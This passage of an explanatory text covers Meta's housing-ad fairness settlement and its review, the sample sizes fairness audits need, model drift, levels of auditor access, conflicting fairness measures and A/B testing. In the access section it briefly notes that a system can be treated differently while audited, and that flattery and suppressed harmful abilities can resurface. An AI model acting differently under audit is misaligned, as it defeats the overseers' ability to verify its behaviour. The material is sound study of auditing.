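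Meta measures the balance by comparing two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is everyone in that group who saw this particular ad. Meta counts impressions (single displays of an ad) rather than people, so each person in the eligible audience counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in those 30 days. It does this because heavier users have more chances to see any given ad.

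The *variance*, which has nothing to do with the statistical term of that name, is the distance between the two audiences:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − actual share|.

If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 62% women, the variance by sex is ½ × (12 + 12) = 12 percentage points. Meta would have to move this share of impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. The agreement uses limits of 10% and 5%, and this ad exceeds both.

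The race measure uses four groups: white, African American, Hispanic and other. Suppose their eligible shares are 50%, 15%, 20% and 15%, and their actual shares are 60%, 9%, 18% and 13%. The differences add up to 20 points and the variance is 10%, so the ad just meets the looser limit.

That limit is fairly generous. If half the eligible audience is women, an ad can meet it with an actual audience that is 60% men and 40% women. Women then see the ad at two-thirds of the men's rate, which is below the four-fifths threshold in US employment guidelines. The 5% limit is slightly stricter than four-fifths in this case. Small groups have even less protection. If 10% of the eligible audience is Black, an ad can meet the looser limit with an actual audience that is 1% Black, because the variance is only 9 points.

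*Coverage* is the share of housing ads that meet a limit. From the end of 2023, for example, 81.0% of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance by race of 10% or less, and the rest could have any variance.

### Estimated race and added noise

Users tell Meta their sex but not their race, so Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on the racial makeup of each surname with figures on where each racial group lives. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain postal area. The odds that a person with that surname in that area is Black are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%.

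Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability that they belong to it is above 50%, so it would count everyone with this surname in this area as Black, although a third of them are white. A higher threshold would assign fewer people to the wrong group but leave more people unassigned. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's figures, found that the choice of threshold changes the results, but accepted 50% as standard practice.

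Meta also adds random noise to its counts by race, using a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. Guidehouse tested the effect of the noise using data on invented users and ads, which Meta processed 30 times with noise and Guidehouse processed without it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports with that title, gives an average variance of 6.7% with noise and 5.0% without. For one ad, the variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs on the same data.

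The noise reduced coverage at the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, partly because almost a third of the invented ads had a variance within one point of the limit. Noise usually makes Meta's results look worse because variance can't fall below zero, so if the two audiences match perfectly, any error makes them look different. It can make the results look better, for example when more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, but Guidehouse found more ads just below in the last period it reviewed.

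### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The review was therefore a commissioned audit, but the government could have rejected the auditor. Every four months, Meta reported its coverage and Guidehouse checked the figures. The table shows coverage for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which made up the vast majority of housing ads, with the agreed target in brackets.

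| Period | Sex, 10% limit | Sex, 5% limit | Race, 10% limit | Race, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 81.6% (73.2%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
| May–August 2023 | 94.5% (87.2%) | 89.1% (79.1%) | 81.0% (76.1%) | 61.6% (57.5%) |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8% (91.7%) | 86.9% (84.5%) | 82.3% (81.0%) | 63.4% (61.0%) |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 87.5% (84.5%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
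| May–August 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 89.0% (84.5%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

Meta met every target in every period, including the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Its widest margin was in the second period, according to Guidehouse, when its coverage for sex at the 5% limit was ten points above the target. In the last period, about one in seven of the larger ads still had a variance by race above 10%.

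Guidehouse's own calculation matched Meta's to the decimal place each time. For each ad, Meta had supplied the number of impressions by group in the eligible and actual audiences, and Guidehouse put these numbers into the formula. An exact match proves that Meta did the arithmetic correctly and didn't misstate the result, but not that the numbers it supplied were right. If 62% of an ad's impressions went to women but Meta's system recorded 55%, Meta and Guidehouse would both calculate a variance of 5% and agree that the ad had passed.

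The invented data was a better test, because Guidehouse knew what went in and could check whether Meta's software sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions as described. While investigating differences in the results from this data, Meta also discovered a real fault. It draws a sample of up to 6,000 users from each ad's eligible audience instead of keeping a full list, and many of its real samples had been too small. In late 2023 only 89.8% of them contained at least three-quarters of the users requested, and Meta's alarm was supposed to go off if that share fell below 99%. In Guidehouse's report on that period, the recalculated coverage still matched Meta's exactly.

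Guidehouse estimated how much the small samples could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway. It made this estimate only for samples of 385 users or fewer, because larger samples have a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. That is a common standard for opinion polls but a strange one here, since the stricter of the two limits is also 5 points. Most samples were far larger than 385 users, so the cutoff probably made little difference to the totals.

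The next review showed that Meta had also left out some housing ads that advertisers had labelled as credit or employment ads as well. Guidehouse added them back, and coverage stayed above the targets.

Imana and colleagues criticise the review because Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data, bought no test ads and received no information about costs. The settlement did let the reviewer request anything it considered necessary to verify compliance, and a court could settle disputes over these requests. But compliance only meant meeting the coverage targets, so the reviewer had little reason to ask what the system cost or whether it reached more people.

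The targets also leave gaps. Because variance counts impressions, an ad that Meta shows once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced by sex. Coverage also gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes the necessary data, and found that the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race even if most impressions came from unbalanced ads. There is no evidence that this happened, and coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group, but that threshold is too low to show much about the biggest campaigns.

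### Testing the system with bought ads

Guidehouse's figures also don't show how many ads would have met the limits without the system. To find out, Imana and colleagues ran two copies of the same ad, one with the system on and one with it off. Judging by Meta's public statements, declaring an ad as a housing ad turns the system on. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers bought ads for other things and declared only one copy of each as a housing ad.

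They used six ads: two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services. They expected the hair ad to go mostly to Black women and the golf ad to white men. For the audiences, they uploaded lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The two copies went to separate lists so that they wouldn't compete for the same people. They tested each ad separately for sex and race and ran each test three times, which made 36 pairs.

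Meta tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore chose Black voters only from some regions of the state and white voters only from the others, so they could tell a viewer's race from the region.

| Variance in the test ads | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| By race, 18 pairs | Above 10% in all 18 | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
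| By sex, 18 pairs | Below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some cases |

The system clearly works for race. For sex, most of the ads would have met even the strict limit without the system, which suggests that Meta's high coverage comes partly from choosing a measure on which many ads already did well.

The test's main weakness is its baseline. Outsiders can't see the make-up of the eligible audience as Meta calculates it, so the researchers used the average audience of the ads with the system on, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average even if the system steers them all to the wrong mix. But there was also a separate check. Meta could match only some of the uploaded voters to accounts, and its estimates of how many it matched imply a list that was 43% Black and 57% white. That is close enough to the baseline to make the result convincing.

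Meta had also extended the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. The researchers labeled the hair ad as employment and credit in turn and ran it on three audiences. When the ad was labeled as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When it was labeled as employment or credit, 55–60% did, compared with 60–65% with the system off. The variance stayed above 10% for both the employment and credit labels. The test shows that Meta's software can treat the same ad quite differently depending on whether the settlement covers its label. It can't show how unevenly Meta delivers real job and loan ads, because it used a single ad that was for neither.

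Across the 36 pairs, the system also reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%, so a landlord with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. For the hair ad, the researchers looked at each group separately. In four of six comparisons, the system narrowed the gap between the groups, but both groups saw less of the ad.

Some extra cost is expected because the system makes Meta show ads to people it would otherwise have skipped. But Imana and colleagues found a cheaper way to balance an audience. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign with the system on. Ordinary advertisers can't do this because they rarely know the race of the people they target, and the settlement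 bars Meta from offering race as a targeting option for housing ads. Meta could split budgets itself using its existing race estimates, but it would then be using race to decide how to spend an advertiser's money, which might raise new legal problems.

### Meta's position and the end of court oversight

Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president for civil rights, wrote that the system helps distribute ads more equitably while respecting people's privacy. In December 2023 the company added in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that the reviewer had verified its compliance. For housing ads, both claims are compatible with the outside test. When the settlement was announced, Austin had also pointed out that Meta would apply the system to employment and credit ads without being required to. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told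 ProPublica that the deal showed that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not of feasibility.

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. Neither side seems to have announced what happened on that date. The agreement most likely expired, since it was written to lapse unless the parties asked the court to change it, but only the court's records could confirm this. The department probably had little interest in an extension, because in June 2026 it also issued an opinion that the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

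Public reporting seems to have stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's web page on the case, unchanged since January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last of which covers the period to August 2024. Five more reporting periods ended before the oversight was due to end. Guidehouse had to send its findings to Meta and the department, so it may have written further reports that neither has published.

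If the agreement expired, Meta no longer has to run the system for housing ads or report its coverage, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The department's promise not to sue Meta over the matter would also have ended.

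## What an auditor can prove from limited access

When Guidehouse reviewed Meta's housing ads, it accepted samples of more than 385 users because their margin of error was at most 5 percentage points. An auditor can do this kind of calculation before collecting any data, to find out how much an audit could prove. The calculation assumes that the model stays the same and that everyone agrees on what to measure, but often neither is true.

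### How many cases an audit needs

The figure of 385 rests on an approximation that works well for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1963, gives a guarantee for any sample size and any true rate. If an auditor draws *n* independent cases from a group and computes its selection rate, the chance that the result is off by *ε* or more is at most

2 × exp(−2*nε*²).

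To be within 5 points with 95% confidence, the auditor sets *ε* to 0.05 and the whole expression to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, or 738 cases. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 1,060 cases, but getting within 1 point at 95% confidence takes 18,445.

A fairness audit compares two groups, and the estimate of each group's rate adds error. By the same inequality, the auditor needs 1,476 cases from each group to estimate the gap between the rates with a margin of 5 points. For the same total number of cases, the estimate is less precise when the groups are unequal in size. If 9,500 of 10,000 applicants are men and 500 are women, the auditor can estimate the gap only as precisely as with 950 of each.

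Each additional subgroup adds to the number of cases an auditor needs. New York City's rules on hiring software call for rates for 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which would take 10,332 cases at 738 each. To be 95% confident in all 14 rates at once, the auditor needs 1,266 cases for each. If a group makes up only 2% of applicants, the auditor has to draw about 36,900 applicants to get 738 of its members. A false negative rate counts only people who actually have the outcome being predicted. If that outcome is defaulting on a loan and a fifth of the group would default, the auditor has to draw about 184,500 applicants.

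Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that auditors have had little guidance on how much data they need, especially when subgroups are of unequal size. They stress statistical power, the chance that an audit detects unfairness that exists. A small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence of fairness because its power is low. Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run. An audit of 100 men and 100 women would find a statistically significant gap only about 30% of the time. Raising this to 80% would require nearly 400 of each.

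A model can also treat men and women alike overall, and Black and white applicants alike overall, while treating Black women badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that the number of cases an auditor needs grows with the complexity of the set of subgroups. The number grows slowly for a simple list of subgroups. To be confident about 1,000 subgroups at once, an auditor needs 2,120 cases from each, about three times as many as for one subgroup, but finding that many members of every small subgroup is harder.

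### When the model changes after the audit

An audit certifies only the version of an AI system that the auditor tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that some conclusions about a system may become misleading within days or weeks.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints for unannounced changes every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first word or word fragment of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect stability, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but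 would not give details, so it is unclear what had happened. The method requires access to these probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for short prompts to which two possible first words of the answer are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one word much more likely, so that the other stops appearing. The researchers detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, the redirection of requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. An auditor can use such checks to decide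 when to repeat an audit, but not to determine whether the model has become less fair.

Auditors can prepare for some changes to a model. Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) considers an auditor who knows every model an owner might be using. By adding up the chances of error for all of them, the auditor can choose a sample large enough to measure the gap accurately whichever model is in use. For a million possible models, this takes about 7,000 cases per group at a margin of 5 points, compared with 1,476 for one model. The auditor still has to see the decisions that the model in use makes on those cases.

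*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) makes no assumption about what kind of model the owner uses now. The owner gives the auditor cases labelled with the current model's decisions and names the family of models it may switch to, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The auditor estimates the current gap in selection rates and searches the new family for models with the same gap. A "weak" audit finds one such model, while a "strong" audit finds all of them, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class.

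An update preserves group parity if the new model's gap between groups is within a chosen tolerance of the old model's. The type of update doesn't determine whether this holds. Replacing a simple model with a neural network may keep the gap within the tolerance, while retraining the simple model on new data may push it outside.

For a weak audit with a finite list of *F* candidate models, they show that a number of labelled samples on the order of

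(18 / *ε*²) × ln(8*F* / *δ*)

is enough, where *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. With a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 86,000 samples for 1,000 candidates and 136,000 for a million. Such bounds guard against the worst case and hold only up to a constant factor, so an auditor may need far fewer.

Most families contain infinitely many models, because a cut-off or a weight can take any value. Ajarra and Basu therefore measure how many different gaps a family can produce. They call this its SP dimension, after statistical parity, or equal selection rates. Suppose two women and one man apply for a loan. A model can approve or refuse them in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps between the women's and the men's approval rates. The minimum number of samples grows in proportion to the SP dimension divided by *ε*². If the family can produce every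 pattern of decisions on arbitrarily large sets of people, no finite sample is enough.

They tried the method on COMPAS data and on students' grades, replacing a simple model with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the students, both above the 0.5-point tolerance they had set. The theory also assumes that the population stays the same when the model changes, so it doesn't cover a bank whose applicants change along with its software. Preserving parity also doesn't make a model fair, because if the old model had a gap of 20 points, every model in the prospect class has roughly that gap too.

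Even an update meant to improve fairness needs its own audit. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusted models' cut-offs by group to equalise selection rates. This narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 where it started below 5 points. In the other five large-gap cases, the gap did narrow when Narla either left out very small groups or set the cut-offs on separate data, so small samples probably explain some of those failures.

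### Queries, internals and documents

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Compare groups, and look for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each word | Estimate behaviour more precisely |
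| White-box | The model's weights and internal signals, and the ability to train it further | Search for failures systematically, and look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer |

An AI system has too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all, so queries can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. If an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen questions and finds no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would fail 300,000 times a day.

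With white-box access, an auditor can also calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can train the model a little further, which may bring back a harmful ability that the developer had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. If its internal signals contained no trace of whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than any set of sample answers. They acknowledge that methods for reading these signals are still imperfect.

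*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system behaves, work for any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, and which matters more depends on the question. An auditor can measure selection rates without a model's weights, and none of the sample sizes above depend on them. But the auditor does need the right cases, so a log of real applications is more useful than the weights for this purpose. Documents can be even more useful. For example, a description of the hospital software would have directly revealed its fault, which was that it predicted costs instead of illness. An unfair system can also pass an audit if it is treated differently while being audited.

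Companies worry that deeper access will expose their secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, agree that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Alternatively, auditors could work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. These are reasonable answers, but nobody had yet built an interface that was flexible enough for a thorough audit and fully secure.

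Deeper access also takes time and money. Companies need staff to set up the safeguards, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2025 outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

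*Frontier AI Auditing* gives very rough cost estimates for its four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors would rely heavily on what the company tells them and could not detect deliberate concealment. At the second level, which might cost $1 million or more, the auditors would check that the model they examined is the one customers get. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026.

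### Why fairness measures conflict

Even an auditor with full access and unlimited data has to choose a measure of fairness. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that some common measures are incompatible. The proof uses three quantities for each group: the base rate *p*, which is the share of people who have the predicted outcome; the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are right; and the false negative rate (FNR).

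In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the model correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives or flags nobody who has the outcome. Suppose a bank's model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both of these groups:

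| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and would default | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged and would repay | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Approval rate | 50% | 80% |

An auditor who compares PPV or false negative rates will find no difference between the groups. One who compares false positive rates will find that good payers in group A are four times as likely to be refused. One who compares approval rates will get an impact ratio of 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold.

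The bank can't remove the conflict by adjusting the model. If it lowers group A's false positive rate to 5% and keeps the PPV at 80%, the model will miss 80% of that group's defaulters. If it keeps the false negative rate at 20% instead, the PPV for group A rises to 94%, so a flag no longer implies the same chance of default in both groups.

The identity explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual rate was nearly twice as high, partly because the tool missed fewer of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off for "high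 risk" preferred by critics who said ProPublica's was too low.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives two exceptions: groups with equal base rates, and a tool that perfectly separates people who will reoffend from those who won't. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. It also shows that a calibrated score can't have the same average in both groups if their base rates differ. The base rate may be biased, since recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest.

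Mathematics can't determine which measure should take priority, and Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical question. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the figures can therefore pass or fail the same model. The choice also has consequences for people. If a court gave everyone flagged a sentence one year longer, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B, given the false positive rates in the table.

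## How A/B tests work and where they mislead

An audit describes a system as it is, but an operator considering a change also needs to know how it would affect users. Comparing people who use a feature with people who don't is a poor way to find out. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who see more error messages are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users see more errors and are also less likely to leave. An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so habits like these can't explain a difference in the results.

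### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind its customer-service chatbot. Its software turns each user's ID into a number that looks random but never changes, and that number determines which version the user gets. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test that sorted an AI design tool's users into 1,000 buckets this way, with 100 buckets getting the old version and another 100 getting the new one. Returning users keep the same version, and both versions run at the same time, so a holiday or a breakdown affects both groups alike.

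Most operators assign each user to a version, but they can also assign single conversations or whole cities. Smaller units provide more data, but one person may then use both versions. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested coding agents by assigning each new conversation separately. That works for comparing ratings of conversations, but not for measuring which version makes programmers more likely to return the next month.

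Before the test starts, the operator chooses one main measure to base the decision on, and several guardrail measures that must not get worse. A team that chooses its measures afterwards can search hundreds for one that happened to rise. When Microsoft's search engine Bing tested extra links in its ads, the main measure was revenue per user, and the guardrails covered how much people used the site. Kohavi and Longbotham report that revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and the user measures fell. Bing could undo this harm by showing fewer ads per search, and the links still earned tens of millions of dollars a year.

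The estimated effect is the new version's average minus the old version's. If each version has *n* users and the measure has a standard deviation of *σ* between users, the standard error of the effect is *σ*√(2/*n*). *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a test of a customer-support agent in which the share of automated conversations rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. With about 17,600 conversations per version, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.9 points. This is slightly too small, because the same customer may have several conversations that resemble each other. The researchers therefore estimated the error by repeatedly drawing random samples of customers and keeping each customer's conversations together.

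The launch decision still takes judgment. In that test, customers were slightly less satisfied on average with the new agent, but fewer of them made contact again within a day (21.9%, down from 25.6%). Somebody has to decide whether the savings are worth the loss in satisfaction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's AI agent for checking and diagnosing A/B tests leaves the launch decision to people.

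A statistically significant improvement is also less certain than it sounds. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) cites estimates that only about 10% of ideas tested at companies such as Netflix and Booking.com succeed. At that rate, 100 out of 1,000 ideas would be real improvements, and well-sized tests would detect 80 of them. Chance would also make about 22 of the other 900 look like improvements, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes would be false.

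Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with the launch of a proven improvement, and that teams roll back about 42% of experiments to prevent damage to secondary measures, known as guardrails.

### Gradual rollouts and shadow runs

In a gradual rollout, the operator gives the new version to 1% of users, then perhaps 5% and 25%, and withdraws it if something breaks. This limits the damage from a bad version. But if the operator only compares this week with last week, it can't separate the effect of the new version from everything else that changed.

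An operator can get both benefits by keeping a random control group at each stage. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports such a rollout of a customer-service assistant, with about 1,300 users per version at the 5% stage. The share of replies that passed a user to a human on request fell clearly, from 5.6% to 3.1%. The share of users who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 points, but the interval ran from −2 to 12, which includes zero. At a later, larger stage, this gain was smaller and measured much more precisely.

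The operator should compare versions within each stage, because pooling the stages can mislead just as pooling jobs can in a hiring audit. If 1% of users get the new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday, nearly all its results come from Saturday, when customers may complain more.

In a shadow run, the operator sends a copy of each live request to the new model and logs its output, but users see only the old model's answer. The new model can't harm anyone, and both models answer the same requests. tianpan.co's *The A/B Testing Trap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends three to seven days of this before a live test. A bank could use a shadow run to learn which applicants a new loan model would refuse, but not whether applicants approved only by the new model would repay. With a chatbot, the comparison becomes artificial after the first answer, because the user's next message responds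 to the old model. An agent that can issue refunds also needs a simulated payment system, or customers will receive two refunds.

### How many users a test needs

Kohavi and colleagues give a rule for the number of users per version:

*n* = 16 × variance / effect²

The rule follows from the standard error above. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 × *σ*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7 × variance / effect², which rounds up to 16.

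For a yes-or-no measure with a rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If 80% of users give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, the variance is 0.16, and detecting a change of one percentage point requires 16 × 0.16 / 0.01² = 25,600 users per version.

| What the operator wants to detect | Users per version |
|---|---|
| A one-point change for all users | 25,600 |
| A half-point change for all users | 102,400 |
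| A one-point change within a group that forms 5% of users | 512,000 |
| A one-point difference between that group's effect and everyone else's | about 539,000 |

To get 25,600 members of a 5% group, the operator needs 20 times as many users. The last row is slightly higher because the estimate of the effect on everyone else also has an error, which raises the multiplier to 1/0.05 + 1/0.95, or about 21.

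Significant results from small tests also exaggerate the true effect. With only 2,560 users per version, the standard error is 1.1 points, so a result has to reach 2.2 points to be significant. If the true effect is one point, every significant improvement is more than double the true effect. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted) by 337%. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors, and the new one had 12 from 75. Detecting a 10% improvement, which is already large for the field, would have required 41,642 visitors per version.

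Rare harms are the hardest to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 and the new version doubles that rate. With 500,000 users per version, the operator should expect 5 cases in one group and 10 in the other. That result would be weak evidence of a difference, because 15 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the operator would need about 2.4 million users per version, and the new version would give around 47 people dangerous advice. For harms like this, it is better to test the model offline with difficult medical questions.

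### Stopping early and losing users

Teams like to watch results as they arrive and stop the test when the results look good. If the new version makes no difference and the team checks once at the end, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it checks at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that a team that keeps collecting data and checking until it gets a significant result is certain to get one eventually, even if the new version makes no difference.

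The team can either fix the end date in advance and wait for it, or use a sequential method, which requires stronger evidence at each check. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys with no real effect, in which the researchers checked the results after every ten respondents. Conventional tests produced far too many false alarms, while a sequential method kept the false alarm rate below 5%. Sequential methods need a larger maximum sample, typically 20–30% larger for one common type, according to Spotify's planning guide, *sample size*. The increase seems worthwhile because the team can end a harmful test early.

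Unequal groups can reveal a fault in the test. Suppose an operator splits users evenly, but the logs show 50,000 users on the old version and 48,900 on the new one. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 tests. Perhaps the new version crashes on older phones before they send any data. The users with the worst experience are then missing from the data, and the new version looks better than it is. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment and lost logs among the causes of such gaps.

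*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes how eBay uses software to check the group sizes automatically. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend hiding all results if the imbalance would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The operator then has to find the fault and usually repeat the test, since nobody knows how the missing users would have behaved. Operators can also run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. If more than about 5% of such tests show a significant difference, something is wrong with the assignment or the statistics.

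### Novelty, spillovers and slow harms

Users may try a new feature just because it is new. A chatbot with a new voice might get 10% more conversations in its first week and 1% more in its sixth. The effect can also grow over time, as people learn to use a better design. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running a test for at least a full week, to include a weekend, and preferably for several weeks. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) treats the length of a test as a separate decision from the number of users, which makes sense because data from a million users on one day can't show what anyone will do in week six. A longer test delays the launch, and the product may change in the meantime, as it did when the operator of the design tool switched to a newer default model halfway through its test.

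The calculations above also assume that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. Suppose a taxi app has 100 free cars, and its new version books them faster. Users with the new version might get 60 cars and the others 40. The test shows 50% more rides, but when everyone has the new version there will still be only 100 cars. A test can also hide harm. If a new model overloads servers that both groups share, everyone's answers slow down and the comparison shows no difference.

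The usual remedy is to assign whole cities or groups of friends, so that people who affect each other get the same version. This makes the estimates much less precise. With 1,000 users per city, even a correlation of 0.01 between users in the same city means the operator needs about 11 times as many users for the same precision.

Some harms take longer to appear than a normal test lasts. A bank that approves riskier loans earns more interest this month and discovers the defaults next year. Someone may come to depend on a companion chatbot over several months. To detect such effects, an operator can keep a small random group on the old version long after everyone else has switched. Those users miss the improvements, and the operator has to maintain the old model for them. If one version drives more people away over time, the remaining users in the two groups are no longer comparable, so the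 analysis has to count everyone originally assigned.

### Measures that reward the wrong thing

An A/B test can be statistically sound and still favour the worse version if it uses the wrong metric. When a search engine gets worse, people have to search more often to find an answer, so the number of searches goes up. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer to count how often people come back, because satisfied users return.

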